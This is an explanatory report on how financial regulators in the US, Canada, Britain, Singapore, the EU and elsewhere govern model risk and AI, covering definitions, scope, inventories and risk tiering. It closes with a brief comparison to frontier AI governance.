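# How financial regulators control AI model risk, and what frontier AI governance can borrow

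## Model risk and financial supervision explained

Model risk is the chance of harm from a model that is wrong or that people use wrongly. Banks, insurers and investment firms depend on models to decide who gets a loan, what a policy should cost, how much to set aside for losses and when to sell. Their regulators have spent about three decades working out how to check that a firm understands the models it relies on. This work led to model risk management, a firm's system for listing, ranking, testing, approving and monitoring its models. Some regulators are now extending it to AI, with more confidence about some kinds of AI than others.

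### What a model is, and how one goes wrong

An influential definition of a model comes from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to turn input data into estimates. Under this definition, a model consists of the inputs, the processing that turns them into an estimate, and the report that presents the estimate to a decision-maker. Other regulators define the term differently. A looser definition is enough for most purposes: a model is a method that turns input data into an estimate, score or other output that people use in decisions.

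Suppose a bank builds a credit score from the records of loans it made over eight good years. A formula uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the chance that the applicant will default within two years, and a loan officer sees the result as a percentage. The bank lends $10,000 each to 10,000 people whom it rates at a 2 percent chance of default, and about 200 of them default, so the score works. If the bank loses $6,000 on each default, it loses $1.2 million in total, which the interest from the other borrowers covers.

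Then a recession comes. The next 10,000 borrowers look the same on paper, but more of them lose their jobs, and 600 default, at a cost of $3.6 million. The arithmetic was correct, and the score may still put applicants in the right order from safest to riskiest, but each applicant's predicted chance of default is now a third of what it should be. The Federal Reserve and the OCC drew this distinction in 2011, when they said that the power to tell good risks from bad matters for a model that ranks, and accuracy for one that forecasts. A bank could keep using the score for a while to identify the safest applicants, but not to set interest rates based on the percentages.

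Meanwhile, the bank's insurance arm uses the score to set car insurance premiums. Nobody there has compared it with accident records. Young people and recent immigrants, who have short payment histories, pay more however well they drive. The score causes this harm even though it still estimates loan defaults as designed.

Federal Reserve and OCC staff traced model risk to errors in the model and incorrect use of a sound one. Both of the lender's problems can fall under incorrect use. A bank can deliberately use a model outside the environment it was built for, by applying it to a new product, or do so without noticing, because markets or customers have changed. In either case, testing the model on its original data would not reveal the problem.

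A model's risk depends on its use as well as on the model itself. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), now in force, separates a model's inherent risk (its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data) from its materiality, which is how much depends on the model. Materiality depends on exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio the model affects, and on purpose, since a model that helps a bank meet a regulatory requirement matters more than one that sorts marketing leads. A crude model used for half of a bank's lending therefore deserves more scrutiny than a sophisticated one used in a pilot project.

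Validation is a critical check, by people who can be objective, that a model works for its intended use and that its limits are known. Outcomes analysis, one part of validation, compares the model's outputs with what later happened. For the invented lender, this means comparing the 2 percent forecasts with the 600 defaults. A two-year forecast can take two years to check in full, and the bank keeps lending in the meantime. In the cover letter to the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), officials warned that validation matters especially in good times, when loss estimates become more optimistic and the data include few examples of stress.

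Effective challenge is criticism of a model by people with the skill, independence and standing to get it changed. At the lender, it might come from an analyst who notices that all eight years of data were good years, whose bonus does not depend on loan volume, and who can make the lending department listen. The lending department will not do this job itself because, as the 2011 text observes, people who use a model seldom question an output that favours them.

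### SR 11-7 and its replacement

US bank regulators developed this approach in stages. The OCC issued examination guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and guidance on validating models in 2000. On April 4, 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve published the joint text described above, which bankers usually call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter. Earlier documents had concentrated on validation, and the main change in the new one was that it also covered how a firm develops a model, how staff use it, and what the board and senior managers must oversee. It asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to review each one at least once a year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the text in June 2017, according to the history in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

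Other countries have since published their own guidance similar to SR 11-7, according to *SR 11-7*, a reference page by MathWorks, which sells modelling software. Canada has gone further than the United States in some respects. Its supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has issued Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027. OSFI's *Backgrounder* on the guideline describes a single framework for every federally regulated financial institution and every type of model, from traditional actuarial tools to AI. The framework does not cover pension plans.

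On April 17, 2026, the three US agencies replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, citing industry feedback and fifteen years of supervisory experience. They expect the new guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They dropped the yearly review of every model, and the timing of validation now depends on the model and its use. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, but the agencies said they would ask the public for information about how banks use both.

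In 2026 the US agencies narrowed the harm covered by their definition of model risk, a change that has drawn less notice than it deserves. The 2011 definition referred to "adverse consequences", with examples that included poor decisions and damage to a bank's reputation as well as financial loss. The 2026 definition refers to "adverse financial consequences". OSFI, the Canadian regulator, also counts effects on consumer protection and financial stability as harms. Overcharging the drivers in the invented example is therefore plainly a model risk problem under Canada's definition, but under the American one it qualifies only if somebody's finances suffer, and the guidance mostly addresses the bank's finances.

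### What each kind of supervisor protects

Differences like this one arise from supervisors' different purposes. Banking supervisors protect the safety and soundness of banks and the banking system. This purpose underlies the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), the minimum standard that most countries have endorsed. A sound bank can pay its depositors and absorb its losses.

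The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sets the equivalent standard for insurance. Its *ICPs and ComFrame* (2024) gives supervisors at least three objectives, the first of which is to protect policyholders. The others are to keep the insurance market fair, safe and stable, and to contribute to financial stability. These objectives do not explicitly include fair pricing, but domestic law often covers it. American states, for instance, commonly forbid premiums that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

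Securities regulators, who oversee brokers, funds and exchanges, focus on investors and the markets they trade in. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO, 2017) sets out 38 principles for this work. *IOSCO Principles* (2023), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), lists their three aims: protecting investors; keeping markets fair, efficient and transparent; and reducing systemic risk.

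Suppose one software company sells the same AI tool to a bank, an insurer and a broker. The tool reads a customer's financial records and estimates how likely that customer is to run into money trouble. It overstates the risk for half of all customers and understates it by the same amount for the other half, so the total is correct.

The bank uses the tool to forecast losses on its loans. The tool's errors cancel out across those loans, so the bank's supervisor would find that forecast losses match actual ones and have little immediate reason to worry about capital. The insurer uses the tool to set premiums, where the errors do not cancel out, because half of the policyholders pay too much and it doesn't help them that the other half pay too little. An insurance supervisor would want prices broken down by customer group, which the bank's supervisor may never have asked for.

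At the broker, the tool helps recommend investments. Half of the clients now hold something too risky for them, and each case is a separate failure to protect an investor. A securities regulator would want a record of why each client got each recommendation. If the tool can also place orders, it might sell for thousands of clients on the same morning. That risk calls for trading limits, which would make no sense for a loan forecast.

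IAIS guidance acknowledges that some countries assign one authority to keep insurers solvent and another to police how they treat customers. In the United States, a separate consumer agency has authority over banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Two sets of officials can therefore review the same credit-scoring model, one to check whether it will cost the bank money and the other to check whether it is fair to borrowers.

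### Laws, rules, guidance and examinations

Regulators have several instruments, and much confusion about AI in finance comes from treating them as the same. Laws and rules both bind firms. Legislatures pass laws, or statutes. Congress, for example, gave US bank regulators the power to act against "unsafe or unsound" practices. Agencies write rules, or regulations, under authority that a statute gives them, generally after publishing a proposal and responding to comments.

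Supervisory guidance is a regulator's statement of good practice and does not have the force of law. SR 11-7 was guidance, and so is its replacement. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), a binding rule, bars its examiners from criticising a bank for "violating" guidance, though they may cite guidance as an example of sound conduct. Two public interest groups objected that this would weaken guidance as a basis for criticism, and one of them argued that examiners need to confront imprudent practices before they become violations. The Federal Reserve adopted the rule anyway, but it also rejected a request to limit formal criticism to breaches of law and demonstrably unsafe practices.

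An examination is a supervisor's inspection of a firm's records, staff and systems. By default, a US bank has an on-site examination every 12 months, but smaller banks that qualify can have one every 18 months. Nearly 200 banks might benefit from a loosening of the criteria in September 2026, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. Guidance gets whatever force it has through examinations, because examiners who have read it know what a well-run bank looks like and ask for the same things. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year, which suggests that some banks had been treating annual validation as a requirement.

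Examiners can do less about a weak model than they could until recently. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) announced a joint rule with the FDIC, in effect since November 2, that sorts findings by the financial harm they threaten. An unsafe or unsound practice, which can lead to a cease-and-desist order, is imprudent conduct that has materially harmed the bank's finances or is likely to, or that presents a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", which obliges the bank to fix the problem, only if they could reasonably expect harm of that kind or if the bank has actually violated banking law. Anything weaker is a "supervisory observation", and the bank may decide whether to act on it.

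Suppose the invented lender never compares its forecasts with actual defaults. The 2026 guidance treats that comparison as sound practice, but the agencies also stated in it that non-compliance would not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor management of model risk amounts to an unsafe practice or a violation of law. An unexpected loss of $2.4 million at a bank with $50 billion in assets would probably lead to an observation from an examiner. If the same untested score decided most of the bank's mortgages, the examiner could presumably go further. The examiner would not consider the overcharged drivers unless refunds or lawsuits cost the bank enough to matter, or the bank had broken a banking law.

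The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), advised banks to keep tracking observations because examiners retain full discretion over a bank's ratings and can draw on the facts behind an observation when setting those ratings. The firm also noted that the Federal Reserve had adopted comparable standards through guidance alone, which future leadership could undo more easily than a rule.

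### General-purpose, adaptive and agentic systems

The hypothetical credit score has one purpose, does not change after it is built, and has no effect until a person acts on it. Many AI systems differ from it in at least one of these ways.

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and that firms adapt to each use. Large language models, which produce text in response to text, are the main example. The same model can summarise a contract and write software. There is no single outcome, such as a loan default, to check a general-purpose model against.

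An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after approval, through retraining, memory, new data or a supplier's update. Customers may therefore be using a version that the bank has not validated.

An agent, or agentic system, plans and takes actions through tools or other software. A lending agent might request a missing payslip, check it against tax records and release the loan. A system can be all three at once. One example would be a loan assistant built on a language model, with a memory of past cases and access to the payment system.

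Technical sophistication turns out to be a poor guide to how dangerous such a system is. In a framework for bank examiners published in November 2026, the OCC (2026) suggested grading systems by the consequences of failure, by how much agency the bank has handed over and by how closely people oversee the result. Its example is a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. (The OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, following an executive order of that autumn. It means the same technologies.)

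### Frontier governance

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and frontier governance is the set of laws, company policies and outside checks meant to limit severe harm from those models, such as help with a devastating cyberattack. Finance appeals as a pattern because bank supervisors have long dealt with private firms that build complicated models, know more about them than any official does, and profit from using them. Supervisors inspect banks on a schedule, read internal records and can demand corrections before a disaster. They also issue guidance, which agencies can revise without waiting for a legislature. But the Basel Committee says supervision "cannot, and should not" guarantee that banks will not fail. That is tolerable in finance because deposit insurance and procedures for winding up a failed bank absorb much of the damage.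 Nothing comparable would absorb the damage from a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, and most of the people harmed would not be the developer's customers, shareholders or creditors.

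## Which AI systems the rules cover

A bank can estimate an applicant's chance of default by putting income, debts and payment history through a statistical formula, or by giving the whole application to a language model and asking for a percentage. A loan officer could use either number in the same way. In the United States, the current guidance on model risk covers the formula but not the language model. In Canada, a single guideline will cover both from May 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act will treat the language model as high-risk from December 2027, while the formula may not count as AI.

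These results are somewhat arbitrary. They follow from a few words in each definition and from older decisions about which firms need close supervision.

### American banks

SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex". SR 26-2 also excludes simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. So a rule that rejects every applicant with an income under $20,000 is probably not a model, even if it turns away many people.

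The change matters for the systems that banks use to spot money laundering, some of which simply flag any transaction above a set amount. In April, the agencies withdrew a separate 2021 statement on how model risk principles apply to such systems. The OCC also withdrew the handbook booklet on model risk that its examiners used and its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, which had an appendix on compliance as well as safety.

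A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, without defining either term, on the ground that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers conventional machine learning, such as a bank model that scores loans with thousands of decision trees.

This exclusion depends on a system's technology, not its output. Without the footnote, the language model that produces a default percentage might well have qualified as a model, because a percentage is a quantitative estimate and language models are statistical. A language model that summarises complaints would have been less likely to qualify, since a summary is not an estimate. The footnote excludes both. Systems that combine a language model with a conventional model are harder to classify. For example, a language model might read payslips and pass an income figure to an ordinary credit-scoring model. The guidance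 covers the scoring model, and the bank should check the quality of its inputs, but the language model that produced the income figure is presumably outside the guidance.

The $30 billion asset threshold has exceptions. The agencies reason that smaller banks' ordinary internal controls usually suffice, but the guidance can still cover a smaller bank if its models are numerous and complex, or if it does business outside traditional community banking. A $4 billion bank that uses a machine-learning score to lend nationwide through an app would be an obvious candidate. The OCC tells community banks that the guidance applies to all of them, subject to these limits. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that the guidance generally does not apply to banks with $30 billion or less in assets unless they have significant exposure to model risk. The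 two descriptions probably have the same effect, but small banks that read only their own regulator's notice could get different impressions of whether they are covered.

The guidance creates no enforceable duty, even for the models it clearly covers. The joint text rules out supervisory criticism for non-compliance, while the FDIC's notice rules it out for non-compliance "alone". The FDIC's wording is more accurate, because the agencies can still act on unsafe practices and violations of law. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to specific reasons, whatever technology the lender used. A bank that cannot give those reasons because it used a language model has a legal problem despite the footnote.

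Despite the footnote, the agencies expect a bank to control its language models, using its own risk management and governance to determine the right controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The main problem with the exclusion is that a bank and its examiner have no agreed definition of competent control for these systems. The OCC partly filled this gap in November with its framework for examiners, which it considers more applicable to generative and agentic systems but which creates no new expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

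Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, told a roundtable in May that the new expectations were not meant for generative or agentic AI, according to the readout from FSOC (2026), the council of US financial regulators. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has said that the guidance covers only traditional models and basic AI. She has also called for an assessment of whether supervisory guidance on AI is "fit for the future", according to the law firm Goodwin's note *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

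The agencies arguably had good reason to wait. SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, and anything they wrote about agents in April 2026 might have needed rewriting within months. That April, they promised to issue a request for information "in the near future". This is a formal set of questions to the public that often comes before new guidance. Nearly three months later, the request was still only planned, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing from the consultancy CRA dated July 9.

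Banks did not wait for guidance on advanced AI, and examiners have had to ask them about it privately. In October, the Reuters article *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI models. The officials wanted to know whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, used AI agents in cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. If the sources were right, the guidance leaves out some of the systems that worry the agencies most.

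### British, Canadian and Singaporean banks

In Britain, whether the rules cover an AI system depends first on the kind of firm using it. *SS1/23*, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that oversees banks, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, but only if they have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, which set how much of the owners' money must be available to absorb losses. Most smaller banks use the regulator's standard formula instead. A lender that does so falls outside SS1/23, even if it uses AI to decide every loan. A bank with permission to use internal models should apply the statement's principles to all its models, including those unrelated to capital.

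The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 statement kept the American phrase "quantitative method" but allowed qualitative outputs. It therefore covers a system that sorts complaints into categories, and arguably one that summarises them. The authority has since revised the statement, according to a notice in its rulebook as of August 2026.

OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) clearly covers language models in Canada. It defines a model as one that applies assumptions or "statistical techniques, including AI/ML methods" to input data to produce results. A language model is a machine-learning method, the prompt is input data and the reply is a result. The US guidance covers only models that produce quantitative estimates, which a language model's replies rarely are, and its footnote on generative AI excludes even the replies that are.

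OSFI can use such a wide definition because institutions sort models by risk afterwards. An institution first identifies every model it uses, including those it buys. It then decides which ones carry more than a negligible risk, and gives those a risk rating and full oversight. The rating depends on how autonomous the model is, how it affects customers, and the size of the business that relies on it. An institution could probably exempt a tool that suggests subject lines for internal emails, provided it approved and tracked the exemption, but a language model that recommends loan approvals would need a risk rating and full oversight.

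The American agencies also want banks to concentrate on what matters most, but they apply that test only to systems that already meet the definition. SR 26-2 excludes an agent that releases payments just as it excludes an email tool. OSFI has banks find every tool first and then triage it. This order suits general-purpose models better, because the same language model can do both jobs and its risk depends on which one the bank gives it. It also creates more paperwork, and a bank with thousands of small tools may come to treat triage as a formality.

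The guideline's treatment of harm is closer to the American text than OSFI's own backgrounder suggests. OSFI defines model risk in the guideline as a risk of "adverse financial impact", and its examples include operational and reputational consequences. The guideline covers harm to customers mainly through the risk rating and an instruction that owners of AI models should consider the potential for biased outcomes. Harm to the overcharged drivers in the invented example would still count in Canada, though less directly.

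From May 1, 2027, E-23 will cover banks, trust and loan companies, and life and property insurers, with no asset threshold. It will apply in proportion to an institution's size, its complexity and the damage that a disruption there could do to others. Foreign bank branches in Canada will also have to follow it, as far as it fits their other legal obligations. A Toronto bank with an American subsidiary could therefore use the same language model in both countries but have model risk guidance for it only in Canada.

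Singapore has gone further, with guidelines specifically for AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and supervisor of the whole financial sector, issued them on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including a stockbroker's chatbot and an insurer's pricing system. They presumably don't cover a conventional formula that does not count as AI, however much money depends on it.

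*MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the guidelines take effect on October 7, 2027. Institutions should meet the expectations in sections 3 and 4 by that date, and those in sections 5 and 6 by October 7, 2028. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance about agentic AI would be useful. The guidelines thus cover agents from the day they take effect, whereas the American agencies excluded agents until they had guidance to offer.

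All four of these texts are guidance, but the regulators give them different weight. Under MAS's general policy, breaching a guideline is not an offence, but how well an institution observes it can affect MAS's assessment of that institution's risk. OSFI calls the contents of E-23 "expectations". The American agencies use the weakest wording of the four, promising not to criticise non-compliance.

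### Insurance

Insurance regulators tend to start from the decision that affects the customer, so the type of technology matters less. US states regulate insurance, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin (a template that each state can issue under its own name) on insurers' use of AI. By the end of 2025, about half of the states had issued it.

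The bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or content that influence decisions. The definition covers generative AI, because "content" includes text and images, and it allows for varying levels of autonomy. State commissioners use the bulletin, which creates no new law, to remind insurers that existing laws against unfair trade practices apply to decisions made with AI, and to tell them to keep a written programme for governing AI. The NAIC has also worked on an evaluation tool for examiners.

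Colorado instead wrote a binding regulation whose scope depends on the data an insurer uses. It took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and the state extended it to private car and health insurers in October 2025. It applies when an insurer uses outside consumer data, such as credit scores or shopping habits, or algorithms and predictive models built on such data. The bank's insurance arm in the earlier example, which priced car cover with a credit score, would fall under it whether the score came from a formula or a language model.

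The European Union's AI Act lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, which brings binding duties and fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two of the listed uses concern finance. One is evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for detecting fraud. The other is assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The list does not include car insurance, home insurance, or loans to companies.

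In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion on the insurance uses of AI that are not high-risk. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to these uses, without adding requirements. In Europe, the opinion would cover the case of the overcharged drivers, while the EU AI Act's high-risk rules would apply if the same insurer had misused the same score to price life insurance.

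The high-risk duties apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, which include credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing. Many accounts still give August 2, 2026, the date in the original Act of 2024, and some other parts of the Act did begin to apply then. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties because the technical standards that companies needed were running late. It first proposed a date that would depend on when the standards were ready, but legislators preferred a fixed one. Press accounts also mention August 2, 2028, which is the date for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts.

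The Act's definition of AI has a gap almost opposite to the American one. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. In guidelines of February 2025, the Commission suggested that some long-established methods do too little inferring to qualify, and it mentioned logistic regression, the formula behind many traditional credit scores. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and lenders would be rash to rely on them for a system that decides who gets a mortgage. Still, on a literal reading, a traditional score could count as a model under the American definition but not as AI under the Act, while a language model doing the same job is high-risk AI under the Act but falls outside the American definition.

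### Securities

Securities regulators have mostly avoided defining AI. The most ambitious attempt to regulate it was a rule for brokers and investment advisers that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed in July 2023. The rule would have covered their use of any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts, guides or directs investors' behaviour or investment outcomes. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Opponents complained that the definition was broad enough to include an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

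That left the general duties in place, so an adviser still owes clients loyalty and care, whether or not it uses an algorithm. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers, likewise calls its rules technology-neutral. In a June 2024 notice, it told brokers that its rules, such as those on supervision and communications with the public, apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool.

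Because FINRA's rules are technology-neutral, a broker cannot argue that its chatbot falls outside them. Neutral rules also remain applicable as technology changes. FINRA did not have to define AI agents in advance, or revise a definition when firms began to use them. But neutral rules do not specify how to supervise a chatbot that holds 50,000 conversations a day, so a firm that knows it must do so may still have little idea how.

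The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) did something similar in a May 2024 statement on AI in services to retail investors. It pointed firms to their existing duties under EU investment law, chiefly the duty to act in the client's best interest. The statement also covers employees who use public chatbots at work without their managers' knowledge, which an inventory of approved models would miss. At the international level, IOSCO cannot bind firms, and its March 2025 report on AI in capital markets covered uses, risks and challenges but set no new standards.

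Hong Kong's securities rules specifically cover generative AI language models, which the American banking approach excludes. The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) issued a circular on these models to licensed firms in November 2024. It applies when a firm uses one in its regulated business, whether the firm built the model, bought it or downloaded it for free. The SFC treats investment advice, recommendations and research for clients as high-risk uses that need extra precautions. The circular took effect immediately, though the SFC acknowledged that some firms would need time to adapt.

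Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, has decided against writing rules for AI and relies on two existing regimes. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and another set of rules makes named senior managers answerable for their parts of the business. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized this as a wait-and-see approach and asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. That same month, the FCA asked one of its executives, Sheldon Mills, to review how AI could change retail financial services over the longer term and report his recommendations to its board that summer.

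The FCA's position on scope is easier to defend than the committee allowed. The Consumer Duty already covers language models, statistical formulas and fixed rules, and it would protect the overcharged drivers without anyone having to decide what counts as a model. The committee's complaint that firms do not know how to comply is stronger. American banks have the same complaint about generative AI, but theirs arises because their rules exclude it, whereas the Consumer Duty excludes no type of system.

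### The instruments side by side

"Guidance" in this table means a text whose breach is not in itself an offence. Each date is when the text took or takes effect or, if it has no separate effective date, when it was issued.

| Instrument | Firms covered | AI covered | Generative and agentic AI | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | Banks, mainly those above $30 billion in assets | Complex quantitative models, including conventional machine learning | Excluded | Guidance | April 17, 2026 |
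| SS1/23 (UK, 2023 text) | Banks and similar firms with approved internal capital models | Quantitative methods with numerical or qualitative outputs | No exclusion in the definition | Guidance | May 17, 2024 |
| E-23 (Canada) | All federally regulated financial institutions | All models, including AI | Included | Guidance | May 1, 2027 |
| MAS guidelines (Singapore) | All financial institutions | All AI | Included; consultation on agents planned for 2027 | Guidance | October 7, 2027, with some parts due by October 7, 2028 |
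| NAIC bulletin (US states) | Insurers in states that adopt it | AI systems that influence insurance decisions | Generative AI included; agents not singled out | Guidance on binding state law | Adopted December 2023; varies by state |
| Colorado regulation (US) | Life, private car and health insurers | Outside consumer data, and algorithms and models that use it | Included if they use such data | Binding | November 2023; extended October 2025 |
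| EIOPA opinion (EU) | Insurers, through national supervisors | Insurance AI that is not high-risk or prohibited | Included | Guidance on binding law | August 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses (EU) | Providers and users of listed systems | Credit scoring of individuals; life and health insurance pricing | Included when used for a listed purpose | Binding | December 2, 2027 |
| FINRA notice (US) | Brokers | Any technology | Included | Reminder of binding rules | June 2024 |
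| ESMA statement (EU) | Firms serving retail investors | AI in investment services | Included, even public chatbots that staff use unofficially | Guidance on binding law | May 2024 |
| SFC circular (Hong Kong) | Licensed securities and futures firms | Generative AI language models | The circular's only subject | Guidance | November 2024 |
| FCA Consumer Duty (UK) | Firms serving retail customers | Any technology | Included | Binding, but not specific to AI | July 2023 |

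## Inventories, risk tiers and documentation

To learn how a bank controls its models, a supervisor usually starts by asking for a list of them. Without a list, the bank cannot tell which models need testing, who is responsible for each one, or what might break when a supplier changes its product.

### The inventory

In Guideline E-23, OSFI tells Canadian institutions to record six facts about every model they identify: an identifier, a name with a description, a risk rating, an owner, a developer, and whether the model came from inside the firm or from a vendor. Models with more than negligible risk need eleven further entries, including the version, the people who reviewed and approved the model, its data sources, dependencies, approved uses, known limitations and next review date.

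This list could have caught one of the invented lender's mistakes. The entry for the credit score would have given its approved use as forecasting loan defaults, and anyone who compared the entry with practice would have found the insurance arm using the score to price car policies. In its 2023 text, the Prudential Regulation Authority asked British banks for that comparison and for the conditions in which each model should perform acceptably. The list would have revealed the model's weakness in a recession only if the developer had written, under limitations, that all the data came from good years.

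Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary of the Singapore regulator's draft guidelines as of January 2026, describes an inventory of AI use cases, AI systems and AI models. This suits general-purpose models better than a list of models alone. A Canadian bank that uses one language model for forty tasks could plausibly write one entry with forty approved uses, or forty entries that don't show they all depend on the same model. Under the Singapore draft, it would list both the forty uses and the model they share.

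Firms also need to record more than the model itself. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers, told American insurance regulators in August that a modern AI system can include the prompt, the information it retrieves, its memory, its tools and its permissions, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). He cited British government tests in which AI models did 59 percent better at simulated cyberattacks, without retraining, when testers let them process ten times as much text. An inventory that listed only the model's name and version would not show this difference.

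American banks have the loosest instructions. SR 11-7 asked for an inventory, but SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve and other agencies, sets no requirements and only calls an inventory "common industry practice". However, it also suggests that a bank monitor the models it considers immaterial, in case they become important, and consider how errors in several models might combine. Both are hard to do without an inventory, so large banks will continue to keep them, but an examiner who finds a poor one has less guidance to cite when criticizing it.

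No regulator has found a way to ensure that a model inventory is complete. OSFI tells institutions to survey their staff for new models, but this works less well when staff don't know they are using one, as can happen when a vendor adds an AI feature to software the firm already owns. Fred Karlinsky, a lawyer at Greenberg Traurig, told insurance regulators at a June meeting that companies may not be able to identify all their AI models, according to the minutes (NAIC, 2026).

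### One model, three tiers

Once a firm has its model inventory, it has to decide which models need the most attention. Under SR 26-2, a model's overall risk depends on its materiality (exposure and purpose) and its inherent risk. The agencies give no formula for combining the two, so each bank devises its own scale.

Suppose a bank licenses one language model and uses it for three tasks. The model drafts internal memos for 2,000 employees, summarises 30,000 customer complaints a year for the staff who handle them, and reads 50,000 loan applications a year, worth $1 billion in total, to recommend which ones to refuse. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so the bank would be applying the method voluntarily, but the method's logic does not depend on the technology.

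When a bank uses a model to draft memos, the exposure is small and the purpose is administrative. A bad draft wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. The bank can classify this use as immaterial, keep it in the inventory and watch for changes.

Staff use the complaint summaries to decide which complaints are urgent, and managers use them to find faults in products. If the model leaves out the central fact in 2 percent of complaints, it misrepresents 600 customers a year. But no loan portfolio depends on the summaries, and a middle tier seems right. The loan recommendations affect $1 billion of credit and involve legal duties to the people refused, so they belong in the top tier.

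| Use of the same language model | Exposure | Purpose | Materiality | Inherent risk | Overall tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting internal memos | Low | Administrative | Low | High | Low |
| Summarising complaints | Moderate | Informs staff who deal with customers | Moderate | High | Medium |
| Recommending loan refusals | High | Affects credit decisions and legal compliance | High | High | High |

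Inherent risk barely changes from row to row, because the model is just as complex and hard to interpret in each job. Input quality varies a little, since loan files have missing payslips. A bank that ranked by technology alone would put all three uses in the same tier. It would then either spend months testing a memo tool or barely test a system that turns people down for loans. If the bank replaced the language model with its old statistical formula for loan decisions, inherent risk would fall, but materiality would not change.

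Regulators would disagree most about the middle row. The American definition of model risk concerns financial consequences, and a garbled complaint may have none for the bank. OSFI includes effects on customers among its rating factors, which raises the same tool's risk rating. The draft questionnaire that the NAIC published in August counts a system as having a direct impact on consumers if it is fully automated or suggests a decision, but not if it only supplies information. A tool that summarises insurance claims for an adjuster would probably not qualify. Imsirovic put claim summaries in a more demanding group, where the reviewer needs enough time, information and authority to question the output. He has the better argument, because an adjuster who never sees a fact the summary left out cannot correct for it.

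Human review also complicates the rating. OSFI rates models on inherent risk, the risk before controls, so a bank should not be able to lower its loan tool's rating by promising that an officer will check each refusal. But OSFI also lists a model's autonomy among the rating factors, and a tool that only recommends is less autonomous than one that decides. The officer could therefore count as either a control or part of the tool's design, and a bank that wants less paperwork will prefer the second reading because it lowers the rating.

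A tier can also go out of date without any change to the software. An employee who has the memo tool might paste in a loan file and ask what to do. If colleagues copy the habit, the bank has a high-risk use recorded under a low-risk entry. OSFI expects institutions to revisit a rating when a model's use changes materially, but this depends on someone noticing the change. Imsirovic described how this happens at insurers. A pilot works, more people use the tool, and the company realises only later that the process around it hasn't kept up.

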